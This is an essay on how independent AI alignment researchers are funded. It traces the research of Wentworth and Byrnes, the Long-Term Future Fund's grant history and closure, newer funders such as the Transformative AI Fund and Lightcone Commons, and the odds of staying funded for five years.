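Wentworth explained the two conditions informally in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating another of Wentworth's applications to the LTFF. The observations are divided into parts. First, the latent must account for everything the parts have in common, so that once you know the latent, one part gives you no more information about another. Second, you must be able to estimate the latent precisely even after leaving out any one part.

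A simple example is a bent coin that lands heads an unknown fraction Λ of the time. X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of the results from 1,000 tosses. The first condition, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), holds because one toss doesn't affect another. The second condition, that either half is enough to estimate Λ, holds approximately because the standard error with 500 tosses is at most √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points.

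Another mind might predict the same tosses using quite different concepts. If one of its concepts accounts for everything the two halves have in common, Λ must be a function of that concept. If it can estimate a concept from either half alone, that concept must be a function of Λ. A concept that meets both conditions carries the same information as Λ, so the two minds can translate between that concept and Λ. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorems hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, and that no more general conditions would guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

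This is a precise result from an agenda that one person started, and it supports the claim that an independent can develop a new frame over several years. There is much less evidence that other people have taken it up. Wentworth told Habryka that close to zero people had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than half a dozen had usefully identified problems in it. Habryka thought half a dozen was fairly decent. The first figure matters more to the case for new frames, because if nobody else uses a frame, it can contribute only what its inventor has time to do.

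Wentworth hoped that building products would give him better feedback than other researchers' comments did. He and David Lorell then spent three to four months on an image editor that used the theory to change meaningful features of a picture, such as the position of one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the project that they came to consider it a major mistake. In 2025, posts under Wentworth's username, johnswentworth, offered cash prizes starting at $500 for solutions to open problems in the theory.

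He has not worked entirely alone either. At the end of 2024 he estimated that working with Lorell made him about three times as productive, and that they would need roughly the same improvement again to feel on track. This is one person's guess about himself, but it is more credible because he had good reason to defend working alone.

Six years after his first grant, Wentworth was still working on natural abstraction. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he called natural latents a major foothold and said that he and Lorell were looking for the next one but didn't yet know what it would look like. One open problem is to explain laws, such as the gas laws, that connect high-level quantities, since natural latents show at most which quantities belong in those laws. The 2024 and 2025 updates don't mention who was paying for the work.

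A reader of the 2025 update doubted that natural latents were much progress, and thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory when he should study particular concepts in detail first. The reader also argued that concepts such as love and humor may depend on having a human kind of mind, so an AI might never form them naturally. The theorems don't settle this, because they apply only to concepts that meet their conditions, and it is unclear whether human values do. The reader said they hadn't followed the research in detail since summer 2024.

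### Byrnes from 2020 to 2026

After his first grant, Byrnes found longer-term support from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that McCaleb founded. They have funded him since August 2022, more than three years as of the end of 2025.

Byrnes has also kept the same basic concern since 2019, when this research was his hobby. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots. He expects someone to copy or reinvent it eventually. The resulting system would learn by trying to earn reward, and its developers would have to write a reward function, the rule that determines what counts as success. Byrnes wants them to have a body of clear research by then on what to write.

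He gives two arguments for working on this. The more diplomatic one is that nobody knows what form human-level AI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different possibilities, and far fewer people are preparing for this one than for LLMs. The blunter one is that he thinks LLMs will stop improving before they reach human level, though he admitted in December 2025 that they had not stopped yet. The diplomatic argument holds as long as there is a reasonable chance that he is right about LLMs and too few people are working on what to do if he is.

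*My AGI safety research* also shows how he uses the freedom to change direction. After years of work, he published a theory at the end of 2024 of how drives such as compassion might work in the brain. He then decided that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns and spent 2025 applying what he knew to alignment. In January he took a week to write about heritability after reading a book out of curiosity, and found that it helped his main research for the rest of the year. Later he dropped a study of what would happen if many powerful AI systems existed at once, leaving only notes. He didn't need a manager's approval for any of this, though he also had no manager who could have stopped him from wasting a month.

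Progress on alignment itself was slow, and Byrnes compared his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud. One of his two broad plans was to give an AI system good desires at some point in its training and hope that they would survive further learning. The other was to base its reward function on human social instincts. He saw severe problems with both and had no better idea. His biggest worry about the second was that human instincts might work well only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power.

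Byrnes planned to examine that question next, and in July 2026 he published long notes on alignment through human-like social drives. By 29 August he had published 19 LessWrong posts that year, including one on ultraviolet light and cancer. His profile describes him as a research fellow at Astera, still in Boston.

Byrnes started alone but now has a host and a coworker, Seth Herd. Herd found a critical mistake in the draft of two 2025 posts, which led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite them completely. Several people elsewhere also read his drafts and argue with him, including Linda Linsefors, who had wanted looser personal ties to serve some of the functions of an organization. After several readers told Byrnes that they couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts, he turned a series of 15 into a 200-page paper.

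### Kosoy and Shimi

Vanessa Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and how to align them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report lists a $100,000 grant to Kosoy for this work, nearly three times what Wentworth received the following spring. The size of the grant suggests that the fund was willing to back one person's ambitious agenda. The report also lists a grant of up to $150,000, made outside the regular round, for Richard Ngo to do a PhD comparing the development of human intelligence with that of artificial general intelligence. A university place was therefore another way to get money for an unusual question.

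A funder could think very differently about similar requests. Wentworth won top scores with a strong record and an agenda of his own. In the same round, Shimi received $60,000 for a year's independent research. He cleared Gleave's high bar for long-term independent work partly because he had a PhD and about an hour a week of informal mentorship from Hubinger. Gleave also counted it in Shimi's favor that he wanted to join an organization eventually and was finding it hard to get a job during the pandemic.

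These few cases are the ones that became well known. They show that someone can pursue one agenda for six years or more, but they are weak evidence of how many people who try will manage it. The odds of continuous funding are a separate question.

### Would a job with a free agenda do as well?

People who prefer independence so they can choose their own research agenda often have a stronger reason than wanting variety. In a footnote to his review of 2025, Byrnes observes that practically everyone in the field thinks many of their colleagues are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. For someone who believes this, taking a job on the wrong agenda could do harm that more pay or better mentorship wouldn't make up for.

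A nonprofit job that let researchers choose their own agenda would address that concern. Byrnes's fellowship at Astera is close to this, whether it is legally a job or a grant. Such a job might provide more freedom than a series of grants. The LTFF funded Wentworth to test a particular hypothesis, and each time he reapplied he had to explain his plans to someone who could refuse. A researcher whose employer had promised a free choice of agenda would need approval only once.

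It is hard to get such a job and keep its terms. The employer must trust the researcher's judgement for years, so the job will probably go to someone who already has a track record, as Byrnes did by 2022. Someone with a new frame and no results yet would still need to work independently first. The organization can also change its strategy, and its promise of freedom depends on the people who made it and on their funding.

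Some new organizations are trying to support a range of research agendas within a single organization. An episode of the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* presents the plans of Sequent, founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus. Sequent aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and a "federated structure to preserve research diversity". Its founders expect different lines of research to help one another, and want to share the costs of security and fundraising. They believe that theory will help people automate alignment research safely, which probably limits whom they would hire. Even if a federation lets each team choose its agenda, the people within a team may have no more choice than they would elsewhere.

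It is hard to tell how many independents would accept a job like this. In their accounts of their careers, neither Wentworth nor Byrnes described turning down an alignment job to protect an agenda. Wentworth left a job in data science, and Byrnes ruled out organizations because of where he lived. If an independent refused a well-paid job with a good mentor to keep working on their own problem, that would be much stronger evidence that agenda freedom is what matters to them.

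### Avoiding the frontier labs

Other people mainly want to avoid working for a company that is building more powerful AI. One opponent of such jobs, advising software engineers, argued that most safety work at frontier labs helps the company scale up its models or gives it an excuse to. A technique for controlling a model can also make it easier to sell, as training on human feedback did for chatbots. An employee who makes an important discovery might also have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

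Even if all this is right, it doesn't justify working alone. The same critic suggested that people with machine learning skills consider METR, Apollo Research, Timaeus, Redwood Research and other organizations outside the labs, and wanted more technical people to go into policy. Someone who objects only to the labs needs a job at one of these organizations, and a funder could help more by paying for more jobs there than by renewing a personal grant. Wentworth's argument would apply only if these organizations also rejected the person's agenda.

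### Where people live and what they need

A remote job could have let Byrnes avoid moving, but he might still have had no say over the research agenda. People who can't work full-time, or who have to care for someone, might need a part-time job.

Some of the problems are administrative. Shimi wrote in a comment on Wentworth's guide that being self-employed in France makes it harder to rent a flat, get a loan or pay into unemployment insurance. He received his funding through a French nonprofit, which handled the taxes and gave him a proper contract. In the United States, Theiss Research administers grants for independent researchers who affiliate with it. An arrangement like Shimi's gives researchers who have funding and an agenda some of the practical benefits of employment while leaving them in charge of their research.

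## What funders have been willing to support, from 2017 to 2026

Wentworth and Byrnes both got money for their research more than once. Whether others can do the same depends partly on what funders think grants to individuals are for. The Long-Term Future Fund explained its views on this more often than most funders, and several of its managers now help run or advise the funds and platforms that replaced it.

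### The first small grants

Caleb Parikh, the last head of the Long-Term Future Fund, recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that few others made AI safety grants when the fund started in 2017. The fund supported both people and organizations. In April 2019 it gave $50,000 each to Ought, a research organization, and to Lucius Caviola, for two years of postdoctoral research at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism. Another fund shared the cost of Caviola's post.

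That month it also made its first grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. By late 2020 it had funded Miles again and renewed its support for Joe Collman a year after his first grant. Adam Gleave cited both as examples of renewals in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session. He expected renewals to be a minority because many grants paid for something with a natural end, such as retraining in a new field or a one-off project.

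Gleave also said that the fund would be happy to be a new organization's largest backer for several years, if its budget allowed. It would renew an individual's grant only if working independently was still the best option, which suggests that it was more willing to make multi-year plans with organizations than with individuals.

But the managers disagreed about this. Gleave said that some of his colleagues worried more than he did about perverse incentives in established organizations, especially in academia, and were more willing to fund people outside them. An applicant's chances of a second or third grant therefore depended partly on which managers reviewed the application.

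### Acting like an early-stage investor

Oliver Habryka wanted the fund to become more like a venture capital firm, backing many young organizations and leaving them to other funders once they were established. He was trying to get better at predicting which projects could win long-term support elsewhere, and at helping them reach that point, because he thought the existing process left grantees with a lot of unnecessary uncertainty.

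In 2020 the fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, with the applicant's permission, but it had no systematic way of finding a grantee's next source of money. Gleave suggested "demo days", like the events where start-ups pitch to investors, but he wasn't sure there were enough funders to make them worthwhile.

Early-stage investing suits a growing organization better than someone who wants to keep working alone. A researcher who needs $100,000 this year will still need about $100,000 next year if the research goes well. An organization that grows to five people at $200,000 each will need $1 million, which is enough to interest a large funder. Linchuan Zhang, another manager of the LTFF, wrote in late 2024 that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A successful independent researcher could therefore be too established for an early-stage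 fund and too small for the funders who were supposed to take over.

A three-year grant of $300,000, or $100,000 a year, could solve this problem, but the funder would have to commit to the second and third years before seeing the results of the first. Byrnes avoided the problem by finding a wealthy patron, and Hobbhahn by founding an organization.

### FTX and the tighter years

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and quickly became a large source of grants for AI safety work. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honor many of the grants it had promised.

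The LTFF had money troubles in 2023. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of its funding in 2022, and the LTFF wanted to depend on it less. To help, Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF didn't know how much money it would have, so it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. It hoped to make several of them after the fundraising.

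The managers already thought the grants on hold were worth making. If 50 applications were good enough, about 30 could go ahead and 20 had to wait. Someone asking for a renewal could be among the 20 even if their work was as good as in the previous year. The fund expected its standard to vary more in future, depending on how much it raised. This is the clearest case of people missing out on grants because of a limited budget rather than a change of opinion. The shortage fits Hobbhahn's remark in 2023 that grants were hard to get.

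In the same year, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, opened a new grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, with Jaan Tallinn as the main donor. Tallinn was a founding engineer at Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, an application should take one to two hours, and about five evaluators would judge it. Lightcone later used the software behind these grants for a much bigger platform.

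### Zhang's account of the move away from beginners

By late 2024 the LTFF was making fewer grants to people at the start of their careers, and Zhang expected the trend to continue. The fund wanted to support more people who had succeeded in another field and wished to switch, and more who already had some training and could do useful research straight away.

Zhang's main reason was that beginners now had better options. BlueDot Impact ran introductory courses, MATS paired people with mentors, and companies, universities and governments had become more willing to hire junior researchers and train them on the job. He thought trainees probably benefited a lot from having a mentor and an organization around them. He also admitted being a grantee was often a poor experience.

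Zhang's example of people with enough training was MATS fellows. Usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the fund, and many of the applications were competitive. He wanted to fund such people while they applied for jobs, even if they would be more productive at an organization. This is Gleave's bridge grant, except that it follows a training programme instead of replacing one.

Supporting all of them would have been expensive. Giving $50,000 each to two-thirds of a cohort the size of Hobbhahn's, which had 58 fellows, would cost almost $2 million. Zhang was asking donors for "well over $1M annually" to cover everything the fund did.

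Zhang also wanted to support some established researchers outside the labs. He estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work. If the fund split the money between these researchers and newcomers, it could support about 5 to 10 people in training or changing careers and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. He thought this might be too few. He valued the independent researchers partly because they might find it easier to criticize the labs, which is a reason to fund independent work even when a job is available.

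One reader wondered whether the LTFF should leave most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and use its own money for things Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. Zhang's plan partly did this, but he didn't trust other funders to cover everything. When he joined in January 2022, there had been serious talk of closing the LTFF and having another organization take over its main functions, including a permanently open application for small grants. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements had still not appeared, and others had closed quickly or done less than planned.

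### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF closed in 2026, though not for lack of money, as it had about $3.7 million left. Parikh explained that he and the other managers had decided to step back, but said the reasons he gave were his own and the others might not share them.

Many other funders had started making large numbers of grants for technical safety work and career transitions, so the LTFF was less unusual than it had been in 2017. Its managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organizations, because Parikh thought full-time grantmakers seldom develop deep views about a field. But a stream of small grants needs steady attention, which was hard for them to give alongside their main work.

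Parikh's last reason was legal complexity. The LTFF was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, and CEA carried the legal risk of its grants. Most grants were straightforward, but many of those he was most excited about were legally complex. His examples included grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. These took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself limiting the grants he would consider to those CEA could manage.

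One participant in the 2020 question session said that a nonprofit can easily give money to another nonprofit, but that rules about how it may use its funds can make it difficult or impossible to pay a person directly. The Ronin Institute, IGDORE and Theiss Research can receive some kinds of grant on a researcher's behalf, but a member of IGDORE's board warned that people without a PhD or publications may still struggle to win academic funding.

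Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. His account shows that funders may turn away individuals they would like to support, even when they have the money. Conversely, better legal arrangements can increase the number of grants to individuals without anyone changing their mind about independent research.

The managers set aside about $2.8 million for people who had already applied to the LTFF and for similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds opened as the LTFF closed. Parikh didn't want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

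### The Transformative AI Fund

TAIF has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. In his launch announcement in August 2026, Lundin argued that organizations were the scarce resource. He thought the field already had many fellowships, courses and training grants, but had done much less to help people start the organizations that would employ their graduates.

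Lundin expected a lot more money to arrive, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what American philanthropists intend to give. Even 1% of the lower figure would be $370 million a year, enough to pay 3,700 people $100,000 each. The 2025 count found about 620 full-time technical AI safety researchers. Funders could not spend that much on personal grants to existing researchers, and assessing thousands of new applicants one at a time would be slow. An organization can take a large grant and do the hiring itself.

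The same estimate can also support a case for long-term independence. If money becomes plentiful, renewing a good independent researcher's grant will no longer displace another worthwhile grant, though the funder will still have to decide whether the person would do better work elsewhere. Lundin's argument is about where most of the new money can go, and it leaves room for funding some individuals.

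EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund offers grants to individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and people can apply at any time. The fund covers technical research and training for researchers. At $100,000 a year, a typical grant would support one person for between about five weeks and 18 months.

The emphasis on new projects may make renewals harder to get. A researcher in the fourth year of the same agenda may have to present the next stage as a new project. EA Funds has no published rule against further grants, but a small fund has reason to expect larger funders to take over, as Habryka did in 2020. That expectation again favors organizations over researchers working alone.

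Lundin also worried that people who could not get money quickly would settle for a PhD or a secure but possibly less useful job. Lundin was mainly thinking of people who want to start something, so this only partly conflicts with Gleave's wish for people to move on to jobs.

He promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, breaking down what the fund had supported, and asked people to judge the fund by its reports rather than its launch announcement. The number of individuals in that report, and what they received money for, will be much better evidence of how TAIF treats independent researchers than its eligibility rules.

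### Lightcone Commons

In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka announced a platform where many donors can fund the same pool of applicants. He expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hoped for similar amounts every three months. At $20 million a quarter, the platform would take less than six months to distribute more than the LTFF did in its whole existence. The early participants included Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the ARM Fund and several anonymous donors.

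Donors can choose projects themselves or rely on evaluators whom Habryka or the donors have selected for their judgement. Each evaluator ranks projects by how much good the next dollar would do. When two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

For example, suppose donor A has $6 million to give and donor B has $2 million. A thinks an independent researcher should get $60,000, while B thinks $100,000. They split the first $60,000 three to one, so A pays $45,000 and B pays $15,000. B then pays the remaining $40,000. The researcher gets $100,000, even though A would have stopped at $60,000.

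Nobody on the platform can veto another donor's grant. This should help people with unusual research agendas, because they need only one evaluator to find their work promising, if a donor trusts that evaluator enough to fund it.

The way evaluators are paid may favor larger grants. They receive 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organization or to 20 individuals at $50,000 each. Assessing 20 people will probably take much longer, so evaluators who choose individuals will earn less per hour.

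At least one grantmaker on the platform planned to concentrate on small grants. In *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, this grantmaker, who reads the platform's applications on superintelligence, expected most of their grants to be under $50,000 unless more money became available. Grants of that size would go only to individuals and very small or frugal organizations. The grantmaker preferred to fund people already seen doing good work over people with good applications, which may put unknown newcomers at a disadvantage.

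The platform also addresses some of the LTFF's problems. The managers imported almost all the LTFF applications that applicants had agreed to share, so one application could reach many donors without anyone forwarding it by hand. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* invites individuals, charities and companies to answer four basic questions about the project, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details. If an individual's work counts as charitable, Lightcone provides fiscal sponsorship, as Rethink Priorities did for Apollo. If a grant doesn't qualify as charitable, Lightcone can pay it through a company.

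The wait may be difficult for someone who lives on grants. The deadline for the first round was 22 August 2026, with recommendations due around 22 October. Anyone who applied a day late would have to wait until about 22 January 2027, five months later. Some applicants can get money sooner from "direct grantors", who can spend a donor's money without waiting for a round. A direct grantor might give a researcher $10,000 immediately. If the next round awards the researcher $50,000, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $40,000. Habryka's eventual goal is for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within two weeks, but Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round.

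The LTFF's own contribution drew a complaint from a reader of the closure announcement, who pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Lightcone had waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid an apparent conflict of interest, but the reader thought bias in choosing grantees mattered more. The complaint applies especially to grants to individuals, because a funder who can't look at an organization's record has to rely more on knowing the person.

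Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants and published a report on them. The number and length of the grants to individuals matter more than the fact that individuals could apply.

### Where an individual could apply in 2026

Other funders had money for small projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, used an earlier version of Lightcone's system. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Liron Shapira, who recommended grants in the fund's 2026 round, urged anyone with a relevant project to apply before the April deadline. *Open Thread 441* reported that a new platform, grantmaking.ai, opened a $1 million round in July for projects to reduce existential risk from AI.

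Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,400, and the average project received about $25,400. Some projects must have received more than one grant, but these weren't necessarily renewals, since two regrantors can support the same project at the same time. Zhang observed that anyone could seek funding on Manifund, but no funder was obliged to read a particular proposal.

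The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, offers more money. The institute says the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and supported 60, or at most 7.5%. Partners have raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), OpenAI uses "independent" to mean research outside the big AI companies. That includes university teams, so a large fund for independent research may do little for people without an employer.

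Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, had made grants for career changes and academic study, but Zhang wrote in 2024 that its AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions.

| Source | Who can apply | Typical size, and how long it would last one person at $100,000 a year | Who decides on a further grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organizations and existing ones with a new project | $10,000 to $150,000; about 5 weeks to 18 months | The fund's own team, which looks for early-stage work |
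| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies in most countries | No fixed size or length | Any participating donor or direct grantor |
| Manifund regranting | Anyone can post a project, but regrantors choose what to read | About $15,400 on average; under 2 months | Any regrantor |
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 round | People with a project to reduce existential risk from AI | $5,000 to $50,000; about 3 weeks to 6 months | Any donor who uses the platform |
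| Survival and Flourishing Fund | People with a project that fits Tallinn's priorities | $20 million to $40 million shared among a whole round | Tallinn, on the advice of the next round's recommenders |
| Alignment Project | Mainly researchers at institutions, judging by the first round | £50,000 to £1 million per project, which may pay for a team | UK AISI |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly organizations, with some past grants for career changes and study | High hundreds of thousands or more for AI safety work in 2024 | Its own grantmakers |

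Independent researchers had more places to apply in 2026 than in 2019, but the usual grant was still small. Someone who needed $100,000 a year would need six or seven average Manifund grants each year, or a new TAIF grant of the usual size at least every 18 months. None of these funders has promised to keep paying an individual for as long as the work goes well. A researcher can combine several sources, but has to convince someone new for each one.

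### Did funders change their minds?

The LTFF favored time-limited grants in 2020, before money became scarce, and in 2024 Zhang still used many of them to help people find jobs. TAIF's interest in organizations continues this preference. If tight budgets were the only reason for short grants, funders who expected much more money should have become more willing to support long-term independent work. Lundin expected much more money but gave priority to new organizations. However, he leads a new team, so his views don't show that the old managers changed theirs.

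In a 2020 Long-Term Future Fund session, a reader asked the managers at the time how they would allocate $1 billion if they couldn't pass it on to other grantmakers. Habryka guessed that he would choose the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million to build support around themselves. He might also spend $100 million over ten years on researchers who worked mainly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with other people checking their work. At $100,000 a year each, that would pay for about 100 researchers for the decade.

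Gleave favored organizations, and would give any whose leaders he trusted as much money as it could plausibly use over ten years. Both managers were giving quick answers to a hypothetical question, and Habryka called his own ideas "really random guesses". But they shared a budget at the same fund, and they still wanted different things when they imagined that limit removed.

Funders never had a single policy on independent research, so the changes between 2020 and 2026 were not a reversal. Tighter budgets, new training programmes and legal problems explain much of what changed. Most public statements by the LTFF and TAIF favor a short grant that leads to something else, but a few grantmakers have always been willing to support the right person beyond that. In 2020 Habryka had to share decisions with colleagues such as Gleave, while on Lightcone Commons a donor who agrees with him can fund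 an independent researcher without persuading anyone else.

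## Whether grants can support one person for years

A researcher who wants to stay independent for five years has to raise money several times. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, but its record is still the best guide to how much individuals could get and how often.

### What the LTFF paid

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The success rate rose from 16% to 30%, while the average grant fell from about $38,000 to $35,000. In the calendar year 2022 the fund made about 250 grants worth about $10 million, or about $40,000 each, according to Linch (2023; the username of Linchuan Zhang) in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. From 2017 to 2026 the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million,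 or about $42,000 each.

All these figures include grants to organizations and grants for subjects other than AI. Many grants were well below the average, and the median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000.

In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, Zhang estimates that $1 million would pay for ten person-years, assuming a typical stipend of $100,000 a year. At that rate, the average grant would support one person for about five months, and the median AI safety grant for about ten weeks. Supporting one person for five years would cost $500,000, or about twelve average grants. If the fund had spent all its grant money to date on independent researchers, it could have supported fewer than 40 at a time.

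### Applying before there are results

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. The average over its whole history up to then was 54 days, because some people waited much longer. Its managers typically worked on grants for 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs, and people could apply at any time. After FTX collapsed, the fund had more applications and less money to give, and its replies became less reliable.

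The fund returned to fixed rounds in 2025, partly to make the wait predictable. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, it asked for applications by 15 February, promised decisions by 31 March and expected to pay most grants by 30 April, 74 days after the deadline. A researcher whose six-month grant ended on 30 April would have had to apply for the next one about three and a half months into it.

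*Some advice on independent research* describes projects that begin to produce results only when the grant is nearly over, so a researcher may have to apply for a renewal with little to show. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a fast track for urgent applications but expected to set a substantially higher bar for them.

For a while the fund could not make any grant that ended after 31 August 2025, so someone whose money arrived at the end of April could plan only four months ahead.

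### The odds of five years without a gap

No funder appears to publish the share of individuals whose grants it renews. The reader who questioned Gleave in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* had seen few second or third grants, but some grantees may not have wanted another. Recent acceptance rates don't help much in estimating renewals. The 7.5% acceptance rate for UK AISI's Alignment Project covers only first awards, mainly to people at institutions.

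This calculation therefore uses assumed odds. If each renewal succeeds with probability p, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of n renewals in a row is pⁿ. Five years of six-month grants takes a first grant and nine renewals. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the chance of getting all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

The last two columns are for someone with enough savings to survive one refusal and apply again with the same odds. The refusal can come before any one of the n successful applications, so the chance of completing five funded years becomes pⁿ × (1 + n(1 − p)).

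| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | No refusals, 90% odds | No refusals, 80% odds | At most one refusal, 90% odds | At most one refusal, 80% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9 | 39% | 13% | 74% | 38% |
| One year | 4 | 66% | 41% | 92% | 74% |
| Two and a half years | 1 | 90% | 80% | 99% | 96% |

A researcher on six-month grants with a 90% chance of getting each renewal will still probably have a gap in funding within five years. One-year grants with an 80% chance of renewal carry about the same risk. If the chance were 50%, roughly the LTFF's 2022 success rate for applications it didn't dismiss at first glance, a researcher on one-year grants would have only a 6% chance of five years without a gap.

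In reality some people have much better odds than others. Suppose half of all grantees have a 95% chance of renewal each year and the other half have a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but 81% of the first group would stay funded for five years, compared with 18% of the second. A few researchers such as Wentworth can therefore live on grants for a long time even when the typical grantee can't expect to.

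### Savings, second funders and longer grants

Savings make a large difference in the table, but they are hard to build from small grants. Six months of living costs at $5,000 a month come to $30,000, most of an average LTFF grant.

A second funder can help as much as savings if the two decide independently. If each has an 80% chance of approving each renewal, the chance that at least one does is 96%, and the chance of five unbroken years on one-year grants rises from 41% to 85%. But funders often run short of money at the same time. If there is also a 10% chance each year that neither can renew, the 85% drops to 56%.

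Recent history suggests that years of disrupted funding are common. A researcher who started in early 2022 and hoped to continue until early 2027 would have seen the FTX Future Fund collapse in the first year and the LTFF put many good applications on hold in the second. In 2025 they would have had to plan around the LTFF's rounds, and in 2026 the LTFF closed. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. New funders have opened, but a researcher has to get to know and persuade each one from scratch.

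A single fund can also change its standard. LTFF managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average was above a threshold. The threshold was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 but later rose to 2.9. A researcher whose applications consistently averaged 2.6 would have lost funding at the first renewal after the rise.

Longer grants are the simplest solution, since they reduce the number of times something can go wrong. The LTFF made some, such as Lucius Caviola's two-year grant. It also published disguised versions of applications close to its threshold, one of which asked for $175,000 towards three years of a PhD. Both people had a university's backing, so the fund was not relying only on its own judgement. The Transformative AI Fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare, so an individual could hope for at most about three years at $100,000 a year. It also started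 with only about $1 million, enough to support two people for five years at that rate.

### Why a renewal may be harder to get than a first grant

The LTFF set a higher bar for renewals to avoid paying twice for a failed project, although renewal applicants have a track record, which should help them.

A first grant also helps the funder find out how good a researcher is. Suppose a funder gives ten unknown people $50,000 each and one turns out to be excellent. The funder has spent $500,000, mostly on ordinary work, but now knows whom to support. The funder learns much less from a fifth grant to the same person, so the research has to justify the cost. This is a good reason to fund newcomers generously and then be strict about renewals. It is also a reason to stop making the excellent person reapply every six months.

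### A researcher who ran out of money

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), a software developer with the username rmoehn describes trying for four years to become an alignment researcher. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other people in the field. For family reasons he didn't want to move, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely.

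rmoehn worked part-time until the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed to support him. Christiano's money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn set his needs at $5,000 a month, which he thought would sound like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer. This had to cover his own social insurance, time off to do his accounts and savings for periods without funding.

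His results did not persuade Christiano to continue, and both the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on during the camp, from March to May. In March he announced that he was leaving the field to do software work he enjoyed, although he later coordinated applications for another camp.

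rmoehn didn't blame the funders. He thought he had studied too little machine learning before trying to produce results, jumped between projects and wasted time. A funder with more money might still have turned him down. But his case does show how a short grant can work against someone who needs training first. He spent months of it on self-study, and then had to convince funders with whatever research he had managed to do in the time left.

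The LTFF also rejected Byrnes in 2020, but he still had a full-time job and could wait for another funder's offer. rmoehn had given up his part-time job more than a year before the rejections, so he could not wait nearly as long.

### Who can take the risk

Hobbhahn thought the risk of independent research deterred people with families or established careers, and women more than men, so relying on it would make the field's gender balance even worse. He called his evidence anecdotal and said he had not looked into it in detail, so the gender difference is not established. Funders could easily check it by comparing the share of women among grant applicants with the share among job applicants.

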